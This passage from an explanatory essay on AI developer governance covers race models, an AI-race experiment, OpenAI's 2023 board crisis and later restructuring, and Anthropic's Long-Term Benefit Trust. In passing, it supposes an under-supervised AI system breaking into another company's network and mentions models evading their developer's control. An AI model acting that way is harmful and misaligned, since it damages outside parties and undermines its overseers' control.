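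Tan's results are about a race in which each side already expects the other to accelerate. He contrasts them with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, the American policy research organisation, in which the two sides first decide whether to race. In that model, restraint can last if both sides think the harm from losing control of AGI would outweigh the advantage of being first. Leaders' attitudes to catastrophe would therefore matter before a race begins but might stop mattering once it is under way. RAND concludes that incentives will probably continue to favour acceleration for now.

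Leaders of AI developers have cited competition as a reason to continue development. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development in February 2026, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival labs kept going, according to Qi. That may have been true of a long pause, but a leader who simply wanted to continue would give the same reason.

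### How much time does a rival take away?

Qi's model can be used to roughly estimate the pressure to release early. Two firms improve their models over time, and whichever releases first gets a larger market share. Each wants to release just before the other, so both release earlier than they otherwise would. The paper is a preliminary draft that other economists haven't yet reviewed, but its basic logic is standard in work on technology races.

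Even a slight advantage from releasing first can greatly shorten the time for testing. Suppose a model approaches its maximum quality at a rate of 100% a year, with diminishing returns, and firms discount future profits by 10% a year. A firm without competitors would release after about 2.4 years. With one competitor and a 52% to 48% split in favour of whoever releases first, Qi's formula gives a release after about 1.4 years. With a 60% to 40% split, it gives a release after less than nine months.

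The firms in these calculations care only about profit. Qi also reports that firms release closer to the best time for society when they give more weight to the harm they might cause, so the leader's preferences still matter. Voluntary promises to wait can also hold if rivals can observe them and detect when one is broken.

Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it privately and release it later. An early release shows everyone whether the technology is safe, and the firm can withdraw the system if it isn't. When private tests are poor and the two systems are very similar, each firm may wait for the other to release first. As the probability that a system is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long. At still higher probabilities, neither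 would release early even if they cooperated. When each firm is waiting for the other, a bolder leader could be more useful than a cautious one. This is less relevant to systems that could do permanent damage, because the paper assumes that firms can always undo a release.

Choi and colleagues find that sometimes a firm would wait if it expected its rival to wait, but would rush if it expected its rival to rush. They call the outcome in which both rush a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". Economic conditions alone don't determine which outcome occurs. The leaders' reputations might also matter, since a firm is more likely to wait if its rival's leader has a record of waiting.

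### Harm from other people's models

A careful developer may be unable to protect the public from careless ones. In *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?* (2023), Gans asked whether funders who care more about safety than profit could limit the harm from AGI by setting up their own developer. He concluded that they would fail, even assuming that the dangers of AGI are real, that safe AGI is possible, and that the funders are willing to give up profit to get it. Their developer can't stop for-profit firms from building AGI first. Once those firms have released their unrestricted products, the funders' developer has neither the incentive nor the ability to keep people from using them.

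Competition is a serious objection to relying on well-meaning people to choose an AI developer's leaders, and it applies most clearly to misuse. If Claude refuses to help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the criminal can try another company's model. The people who chose Anthropic's board can do little about that directly.

But developers can also cause harm that nobody else would have caused in their place. For example, an AI system working on a developer's own computers with too little supervision might break into another company's network. A more careful leader could prevent that accident, even if every rival were careless. Such accidents add up across developers, so appointing a better leader at one company reduces the total. Polborn's model, in which only the most reckless developer matters, fits a single catastrophe that would affect everyone better than it fits these smaller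 accidents.

### An experiment on falling behind

Evidence on how people behave in AI races is scarce. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people, playing online in pairs, acted as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and immediately earned them more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points.

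The winner of the race could still lose everything in a setback, and the risk depended on how often they had chosen Unsafe. Choosing it in every round brought the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and choosing it in half the rounds brought half that risk. Before the race, the players also chose among gambles, a standard measure of willingness to take risks.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and both failed. Players were about equally likely to choose Unsafe whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their choices among the gambles didn't predict how they played. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's last move. When the race was tied and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

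The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind did choose Unsafe more often, but the effect was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first moves. It also applied mainly after both players had chosen Safe. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on them.

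People's attitudes to risk made no detectable difference in the experiment, but this is only limited evidence that competition matters more than who is in charge. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, while a real leader's mistake could harm millions of people. How people gamble with their own money may be a poor guide to how careful they would be with other people's lives.

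Players who chose Unsafe in the first round, before their rival had done anything, were more likely to choose it later, though this result too was weaker in the most detailed analysis. For a board choosing a chief executive, a candidate's conduct in earlier races may therefore be more informative than a test of their general attitude to risk. If players tend to copy each other, an early unsafe choice by one company can also start a run of unsafe choices by both. A leader who begins carefully at least avoids starting one.

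## Formal power and real power: OpenAI's board

An appointer can have the legal right to replace a leader and still be unable to do so. On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole gave the standard account of this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). *Formal authority* is the legal right to decide. *Real authority* is effective control over the decision, and it often belongs to whoever knows most.

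In their model, a principal and an agent are looking for a new project. Some projects would be disastrous, so nobody picks one at random. The principal finds out what each project is worth with probability E, and the agent does with probability e. If the principal finds out, it picks its favourite. If only the agent does, the agent recommends a project and the principal approves it, as long as the agent's favourites are good for the principal on average. So the principal has real authority over only a share E of the decisions, and the agent over a share (1 − E)e.

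Suppose a board can judge one release plan in ten for itself, and the chief executive can judge nine in ten. The board then really decides 10% of plans and the chief executive 81%, even though every plan needs the board's formal approval. For the other 9%, neither knows enough to go ahead.

The board could try to learn more, but this can discourage the leader, because a leader who expects to be overruled puts less work into finding good projects. Suppose e = 1 − E, and the leader's favourite plan is worth 1 to the board 60% of the time and nothing otherwise. The board's expected gain is then E + 0.6(1 − E)². A board that never learns anything gets 0.60, one that learns a fifth of the time gets 0.58, and one that learns half the time gets 0.65. In this example, a little oversight is worse than none because it discourages the leader without telling the board much. This is less of a problem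 for a board that mainly wants to prevent harm, since a leader who gives up on a risky launch does no damage.

Real authority has sources besides knowledge. In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argued that power comes from controlling access to anything the business can't do without, including particular people. OpenAI's board lacked information before it dismissed Altman, and it turned out afterwards that it also didn't control access to the people the company needed.

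### What the board knew

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three were insiders, namely Altman, company president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. Investors elected none of the members, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, didn't have a seat.

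Toner has described a board with little real authority. In *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that she learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. In a 2024 interview that Transformer reproduced in part, she accused Altman of "outright lying to the board". She said he had given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes and had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

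Altman allegedly told the board in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved certain features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. The investigation also reported that in autumn 2023 Sutskever compiled about 70 pages of memos on Altman and Brockman from internal messages and personnel documents.

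Toner also said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI #12*, treats that attempt as one of the real causes of Altman's dismissal, and rejects the explanation that people worried about AI safety plotted against him. If a leader can get directors removed, the people who are supposed to choose the leader start to depend on the leader's approval.

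### Five days in November 2023

Four votes out of six were enough to dismiss Altman. Toner later explained that the directors told almost nobody beforehand because they expected him to fight back if he found out. According to an online history by Neuron Makers, Altman joined what he had assumed was a routine video call on Friday 17 November, and Sutskever told him he had been dismissed. The board also removed Brockman as its chair, and he resigned from the company that day.

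The directors publicly gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and offered no examples. The next day, Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023) called this an "unexplained sin". The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

Altman went home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". His phone records show more than 12 hours of calls a day, according to passages from The New Yorker quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI #16*. By Sunday, investors were trying to reinstate him, according to Mollman's *OpenAI investors' race to reinstate Sam Altman* (2023). A company lawyer also pressured the directors, which Toner regarded as an "intimidation" tactic, according to Robison's *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (2023).

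Murati wanted Altman back, so on Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and Altman returned. The letter said that Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in dismissing Altman.

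Many employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the company collapsed, employees would lose the chance to sell.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal under which Altman would return as chief executive. The new board would consist of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four old directors to stay. In the negotiations, the old directors got Altman and Brockman to return without their board seats and Altman to accept an investigation into what had happened. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale finished the investigation.

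Taylor later said that WilmerHale had found no sign that worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances led to the dismissal. Toner and McCauley objected that neither staff nor the public could read the report. Both accounts could be true, because directors can stop believing what a chief executive tells them, including about safety, without thinking that any particular product is dangerous. The episode therefore shows how hard it was for this board to remove a leader, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the board could have stopped a dangerous release.

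### What defeated the board

The board's formal authority held up. No court ruled that the directors lacked the power to dismiss Altman, and investors could not vote them out. But the directors could not make people work for a company without him.

OpenAI could not have replaced its researchers quickly. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, cites a technologist's past estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has since grown, but losing such people can still be fatal to an AI developer.

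Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable. An employee who resigned alone would have given up valuable shares for an ordinary new job. If nearly everyone left for Microsoft, which already had the data centres and a licence to OpenAI's technology, they could continue much the same work, and anyone who stayed would be at a company with almost no staff. Each signature therefore made the next one easier, which makes the letter a poor measure of how many employees wanted Altman back. Toner attributed much of his support to fear of retaliation, and said that staff believed the only alternative to his return was the company's destruction.

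The staff's labour was therefore the decisive resource, and Microsoft's money and computers gave them somewhere else to work. Neither the labour nor Microsoft's resources belonged to Altman. If most employees had trusted the board's judgement, they could have protected it from investors by making the same threat to leave. This fits Posen's argument that central banks stay independent only when somebody with influence defends their independence.

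### Could the board have won?

Many observers think the directors had a good case but handled it badly. Zvi says they "botched" the dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, the board acted within its powers but moved in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond. The summary came from the board that replaced these directors, so it is hardly neutral, but its criticisms are specific.

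The directors asked 770 people to accept a large personal loss but would not explain why they had dismissed Altman. They could have asked the executives who complained about him to sign statements, had a permanent successor ready, told Microsoft in advance, and completed the share sale first so that employees had less to lose. They could also have started with an independent investigation and dismissed him only after it reported.

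The opposite view is that no board could have won. Altman was the public face of OpenAI, which needed billions of dollars from outside investors and depended on staff whom its rivals wanted to hire. To prepare seriously, the board would have had to tell more people, any of whom might have told Altman. He could then have rallied investors and staff before the vote instead of after it.

Sutskever's change of mind suggests that better explanations alone would not have been enough. He had collected the evidence himself and knew the case against Altman as well as anybody, and he still signed the letter once the company seemed about to collapse. Murati, who had also shared her concerns with the board, changed sides too. But both did so after the board had lost control of events, and they might have kept supporting it if it had prepared better.

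With more preparation, the board could probably have got better terms and perhaps a different chief executive. By Monday it was too late, because every employee had a job waiting at Microsoft and the directors could keep their formal authority only over a company with almost no staff. Toner reportedly argued during the crisis that letting OpenAI collapse could be consistent with its mission. But the collapse would not have made anyone safer if the same people had gone on to build the same models at Microsoft.

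### The structure since October 2025

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, in October 2025. It had first proposed separating the business from the nonprofit altogether, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, pressed it to keep the nonprofit in control. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation.

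The Foundation's directors choose their own successors and the directors of OpenAI Group. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation has the "sole power" to appoint the company's directors as long as it holds a special class of shares, called Class N. The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell itself, or issue most kinds of new shares that carry votes on directors.

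The word "sole" applies only to appointing directors, which explains why critics and officials have seemed to disagree about the Foundation's control. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove a director. The other shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any 12 months, and only the Foundation can choose the replacements. With one vote per share and the 26% stake it held at the time, the Foundation could block a removal unless about 90% of the other shares voted for it. Shareholders are therefore a modest threat to directors who care about the mission, at least until new share sales dilute the Foundation's stake.

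California's terms go further on safety than a right to step in. They require a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Requiring approval is stronger than allowing a veto, because a release can't go ahead if the committee says nothing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) that the committee has the final say on new models, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. Outsiders can't check exactly how far this power extends, because a September 2024 document that OpenAI has not published defines part of it.

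The committee was much less independent at first. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, Altman was a member and it could only make recommendations to the board (OpenAI, 2024). According to OpenAI, he was still a member when Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, joined that summer. In September 2024, Kolter became chair, Altman left, and the committee gained the power to delay releases. The attorneys general's terms now bar its chair from sitting on the company's board.

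The new arrangements fix some of the weaknesses that the board had in November 2023.

| The board's problem in 2023 | What has changed |
|---|---|
| It depended on Altman for information | The committee's chair can attend every company board meeting and receives the directors' papers, plus extra material on safety |
| Its main weapon was to dismiss the leader | The committee can halt a release and leave the leader in place |
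| Officials had general powers over charities but no agreed terms to enforce | Two attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks specific commitments |
| Staff could leave together for another company | Nothing in the terms prevents this |
| Staff and investors stood to lose money | The Foundation now stands to lose a great deal too |

Giving the committee the power to halt a release is probably the most useful change. Few engineers would resign over a two-month delay, and the committee could impose one without having to find a new chief executive. So it could halt a release even when dismissing the chief executive would wreck the company.

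The committee still needs to know when to use its power. Not For Private Gain questions whether part-time directors can oversee thousands of employees at the forefront of a fast-moving field, and calls for the committee to have full-time staff and outside experts. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an approval right gives the committee formal authority over every release, but it will mostly approve what managers propose if it can rarely judge the evidence itself. According to IBTimes UK, a former OpenAI researcher told The New Yorker that Altman had a habit of creating structures that looked constraining "on paper" and later getting around them.

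Money may also make the Foundation reluctant to act. When the reorganisation closed, Taylor, who chairs both boards, pointed out that the Foundation's stake would gain value if the company did well, and that the Foundation would spend the money on its charitable work (Fortune, 2025). By the spring of 2026, OpenAI's lawyers were valuing the stake at roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. If halting a release lowered the company's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion that it could have spent on medical research or AI safety. Not For Private Gain raises a particular concern about the Foundation's right to extra shares if the share price rises tenfold, which could lead it to favour speed. The directors don't keep this money, but people who run charities care about having more to give away.

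### Who can enforce the terms?

California's terms make it harder for OpenAI to quietly withdraw its promise to protect its overseers. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission, let somebody else take control, or give up its sole right to appoint the company's directors. The attorney general can hire experts to study the plan at the Foundation's expense. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

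The attorneys general get twenty-one days' notice but no veto. One who objected would have to persuade OpenAI to back down or ask a court to stop it. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that both offices have reserved the right to go to court. The terms are also narrower than the old structure in one respect. OpenAI Group's directors must put the mission ahead of profit only on safety and security, and not, for example, when they decide how the company lobbies legislators.

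Elon Musk, a donor who helped found OpenAI, tried to enforce its original purpose by suing it, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He accused them of manipulating him into giving $38 million to a nonprofit and then attaching a for-profit business to it, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he couldn't have sole control of the company, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

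After a three-week trial, an advisory jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. The jurors stopped at the first question on the form (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026) and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

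The verdict did not change the Foundation's control of OpenAI or settle whether the restructuring was lawful. It also showed how hard it is for private individuals to hold a charity to its purpose, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. That task now falls mainly to the attorneys general. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who under OpenAI's mission are "all of humanity", as Delaware News points out. The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the new structure, so they are unlikely to challenge it now, but they can insist that OpenAI follow the terms of the reorganisation.

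### Two bankers and a safety researcher

The 2026 appointments show how the Foundation's directors are using their power to choose. When David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July, Taylor said their experience would matter as OpenAI served "more businesses and people around the world". Dina reports that OpenAI was then considering a stock market listing as early as 2027.

The two bankers could make OpenAI's leaders more attentive to the share price. They could also be directors whom investors know and trust, which the board lacked in 2023. If the board ever had to dismiss Altman again, a banker could explain the decision to shareholders far more convincingly than Toner or McCauley could have. It is unclear whether Vélez or Vince would vote for such a dismissal.

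Paul Christiano is a very different choice. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated a 4% chance that people catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI over the next year, and a 15% chance over the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining. Few companies appoint a director who says such things publicly. Taylor praised his technical judgement, and the OpenAI Foundation said it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

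On the safety committee, Christiano's knowledge may matter more than his vote. He can't outvote his colleagues, but he has spent years studying how AI systems go wrong, so he can judge evidence that other directors would have to take on trust. His expertise raises the committee's real authority without changing any rule. As an observer on the company's board, he can also hear what managers tell the directors.

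He has kept a job at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government office that tests advanced AI models. He will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This prevents him from testing the models of a company he helps oversee, or those of its competitors, but the government loses one of its best-qualified people for that work.

His appointment also met a Delaware requirement that the Foundation have, by late October 2026, at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board. He joined Kolter as the second about seven weeks before the deadline. California's version is slightly different and requires "one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides Kolter. Read literally, that means someone who was already on the Foundation's board in October 2025, which Christiano was not.

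Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors, including Altman, before the 2026 appointments. If none of them has left, there are now eleven, and all but Kolter and Christiano serve on both boards. Those two would need the votes of at least four of the other nine to form a majority to replace the company's directors. The attorneys general require directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training on their duties to each, but training doesn't provide an independent review of their decisions.

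### Does safety depend on trusting one person?

Toner, who now runs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, no longer focuses mainly on Altman. In an interview in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), she welcomed OpenAI's decision to delay a model but said the problem went beyond one company. Every leading developer says it wants to build AI responsibly, but she doubts that any developer with a competitor close behind can be counted on to weigh the risks as the public would.

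She told SRF that companies should be made to disclose how they make decisions and what risks they see, and to let independent examiners check whether they do what they claim. On this view, safety shouldn't depend on trusting one person, however carefully a board has chosen them. The events of 2023 support her, because the directors came to distrust the leader they had chosen and then found that they couldn't replace him.

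The best reply is that checks depend on people too. According to The New Yorker, Toner asked for the documents, and that is how the board learned that the safety panel had not approved those features. A more trusting director with the same powers might have taken Altman's word. Examiners also have to report to someone, who must still decide whether to hold a model back.

Toner points out that there is no settled science of how to develop AI safely. An accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules, but someone who examines an AI model will often have to report that the evidence is unclear. The decision then depends on how the leader and the safety committee weigh uncertain risks, so it matters who chose them.

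Christiano's position combines the two views. He thinks developers can do a lot on their own to reduce the danger, including slowing down, and he joined OpenAI's board to help. But he also asks the rest of the world to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. A board that agreed with him would choose its chief executive carefully and give outside examiners access that the chief executive couldn't withdraw.

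## Appointers with no financial stake: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI, so it could lose billions of dollars by halting a release. Anthropic tried to avoid that conflict of interest by letting people who own none of the company choose most of its directors.

A *disinterested appointer* is someone who can choose a company's leader, or the directors who choose the leader, and who makes no money from what the company then does. The term covers only financial interests, so such a person may still care about their reputation, a friendship with the founders or a future job.

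### The argument for having nothing to gain

The case for appointers with no financial stake rests on the premise that leaders respond to whoever chooses them. If appointers who profit from rapid AI development choose leaders who pursue it, then appointers should be people with nothing to gain from it.

The evidence from central banks for the first premise is mixed. Governments got different policies by choosing different central bankers, but Kevin Warsh voted to raise interest rates even though Donald Trump had expected cuts. The premise fits founders least well. Dario Amodei had run Anthropic for about two years when the Trust was created, so he doesn't owe it his job. The Trust also chooses directors, not the chief executive, so it influences him indirectly, through the directors. It could have much more influence on the choice of his successor.

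The second premise, that a financial stake makes appointers favour speed, is true only within limits. Suppose an early release would add 1% to the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion, which is $15 billion. It would also bring a small extra chance, p, of an accident that wiped out the company and cost everyone else $6 trillion. Shareholders gain on average if:

p × $1.5 trillion < $15 billion

They therefore favour the release when p is below 1%. Counting everybody's losses, the release is worthwhile only if:

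p × $7.5 trillion < $15 billion

This requires p to be below 0.2%. Between 0.2% and 1%, shareholders profit from a release that does more harm than good. Above 1%, shareholders would also want to wait, so it would make no difference whether the appointer owned shares.

Shareholders who plan to sell soon have less reason to delay releasing a model, because any accident may happen after they have sold. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, most existing holders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days and the founders for up to a year, with some exceptions, according to The Tech Portal. Criminals might take longer than that to find the worst uses of a new model.

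The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises, because someone with nothing to gain from speed may still lack a reason to be careful. If p is 0.5%, an investor who owns 2% of the company expects to gain $150 million from the early release. A trustee with no shares, as one of roughly eight billion people, expects to lose about $4. That trustee has no selfish reason to want the release and hardly any to spend time reading test results.

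An appointer who would lose money from an accident might be even better than one with no financial stake. Inflation hurt bankers, so they defended independent central banks, and an insurer that had to pay for AI accidents would have a similar reason to want careful leaders. But Anthropic warns investors that the damages from a catastrophe could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If nobody can be given a large enough stake in avoiding disaster, appointers with no financial stake may be the best available.

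### What trustees without a stake may lack

People who own no shares may know too little about the company to choose well. Anthropic's trustees seem better informed than most outsiders. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that they often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety. The company's certificate of incorporation also requires it to tell the Trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Still, trustees who hear about a model at a meeting depend on what managers choose to present, as most directors do.

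Trustees may also lack motivation or have the wrong incentives. Weinberg and Pau report that they receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Their pay doesn't depend on the share price, but a trustee who wants to keep it has a reason to avoid quarrels. The prospect of a later job could matter more. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to be Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of this job influenced him as a trustee. But trustees, like the central bankers Adolph studied, could be tempted to please potential future employers. Anthropic could reduce the temptation by promising not to hire trustees for a few years after they leave.

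Accountability is the hardest of these problems because the arrangement is meant to be free of shareholders. Trustees serve one-year terms. The existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic" (Anthropic, 2026), so the company has some say in who oversees it. The founders also helped select the first trustees. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said this could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

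Anthropic can enforce the Trust's terms, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). That list does not include people whom a dangerous model might harm. OpenAI's terms give the public a stronger representative, because two attorneys general can take the company to court.

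### How the Trust works

In an ordinary public benefit corporation, directors may put the mission ahead of profit, but shareholders elect all of them and can replace any whose decisions they dislike. At Anthropic, the Trust's Class T share lets the Trust, instead of the shareholders, elect a majority of the board. The share generally carries no other voting rights.

The Trust has votes but no money, the reverse of Anthropic's charitable fund. In October 2026, the company said it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, separate from the Trust, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). The shares carry no votes while the fund holds them, Zvi explains. The OpenAI Foundation has both voting power and charitable money, but Anthropic's trustees can support a costly delay without reducing a charity budget of their own.

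Anthropic introduced the Trust's powers gradually. It created the Class T shares in 2023, when it closed a funding round, and the number of seats the Trust could fill then rose with time and further fundraising. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* promised that the Trust would choose a majority of the board within four years whatever happened. The gradual start gave investors and founders time to see how an untested body behaved before it could replace most of the board.

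The founders also allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority grew as the Trust gained seats, and is reportedly 85%. The provision protects the company from incompetent or reckless trustees, but it also lets determined shareholders get rid of trustees who are doing their job.

The mechanism for shareholders to override the trustees seems to be in the agreement that governs the Trust, as loops found none in the certificate of incorporation. The certificate allows the Class T share to become an ordinary share, but only if the Trust agrees and several classes of shareholders approve by large majorities.

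The founders now control 50.1% of the votes on general matters. If the 85% threshold for abolishing the Trust still applied and the votes counted in the same way, nobody could abolish it without the founders, and the founders would need about 70% of the remaining votes. The calculation is probably different, because employees hold special Class E shares that vote on a few important matters. If Zvi is right that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, the Trust is better protected from outside investors than from the people it oversees.

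### A slow start and a short-lived majority

The Trust took almost three years to choose a majority of the board.

| Date | Change to Anthropic's board | Directors chosen by the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data company Confluent, joins | 1 |
| 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins | 2 |
| Early 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joins | 3 |
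| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis, joins | 4 of 7 |
| May 2026 | Kreps leaves | 3 of 6 |

Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment didn't say who had chosen him, but loops worked out by elimination that it must have been the Trust.

By some accounts, the Trust could have chosen a majority of Anthropic's board by the end of 2024. To critics, the delay suggests that the trustees were reluctant to use their power. Defenders can reply that the Trust met the four-year deadline, and that filling a seat quickly with the wrong person would have been worse than leaving it empty.

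The empty seat in 2026 is harder to defend. Kreps resigned in May, probably because of a conflict of interest, and the Trust still hadn't replaced him on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Amodei, the chief executive, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so for at least four months he and the other two shareholder-chosen directors could win an ordinary vote against all three of the Trust's. The Trust could have ended this at any time by appointing one more director.

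Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, two of the Trust's original trustees, finished their terms in January 2026. After Cuéllar left in August, only three of the five seats were filled. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, is the only one of the original five still serving. Five people have left the five-seat body in about three years. Cukierman and colleagues found that central banks seemed to lose independence when governors lasted only four or five years. The comparison is loose, since nothing suggests that Anthropic pushed any trustees out, but short service still makes it harder for trustees to learn enough to challenge managers who have been there from the start.

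### Good governance or AI safety?

The Trust had four members in late October 2026. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department. Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, is a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

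None of them made a career in AI safety research. Zvi thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024 to work for the US government. Without someone like him, the trustees may find it hard to judge whether a prospective director understands how an AI model could evade its developer's control.

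The directors the Trust has chosen also fit Zvi's description, since most of them came from running large organisations. A board supervising one of the world's most valuable companies needs such people, but ordinary investors would probably have chosen the same kind of directors. If so, using appointers with no financial stake has made less difference than the theory predicts.

Narasimhan is the best counterexample. According to Anthropic, he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. Deciding whether the evidence is good enough to give a drug to millions of people is much closer to releasing an AI model than running a film service is. But unlike Anthropic's board, a drug company has a regulator that makes the final decision, so its chief executive can be optimistic and leave the regulator to say no.

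Defenders also see an advantage in choosing trustees from several fields. When Cuéllar joined, Shah argued that the Trust needed people who understood how AI was changing economies and the balance of power between countries. A safety researcher might miss the dangers in those changes. Bernanke said that how AI turns out will depend partly on "the institutions we build around it", according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. He also led the Federal Reserve when it had to make unpopular decisions under political pressure, an experience few AI researchers have had.

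### Advice that outsiders can't check

In 2026, Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. The trustees reportedly advised the company on this limited release, their best-known involvement in a safety decision.

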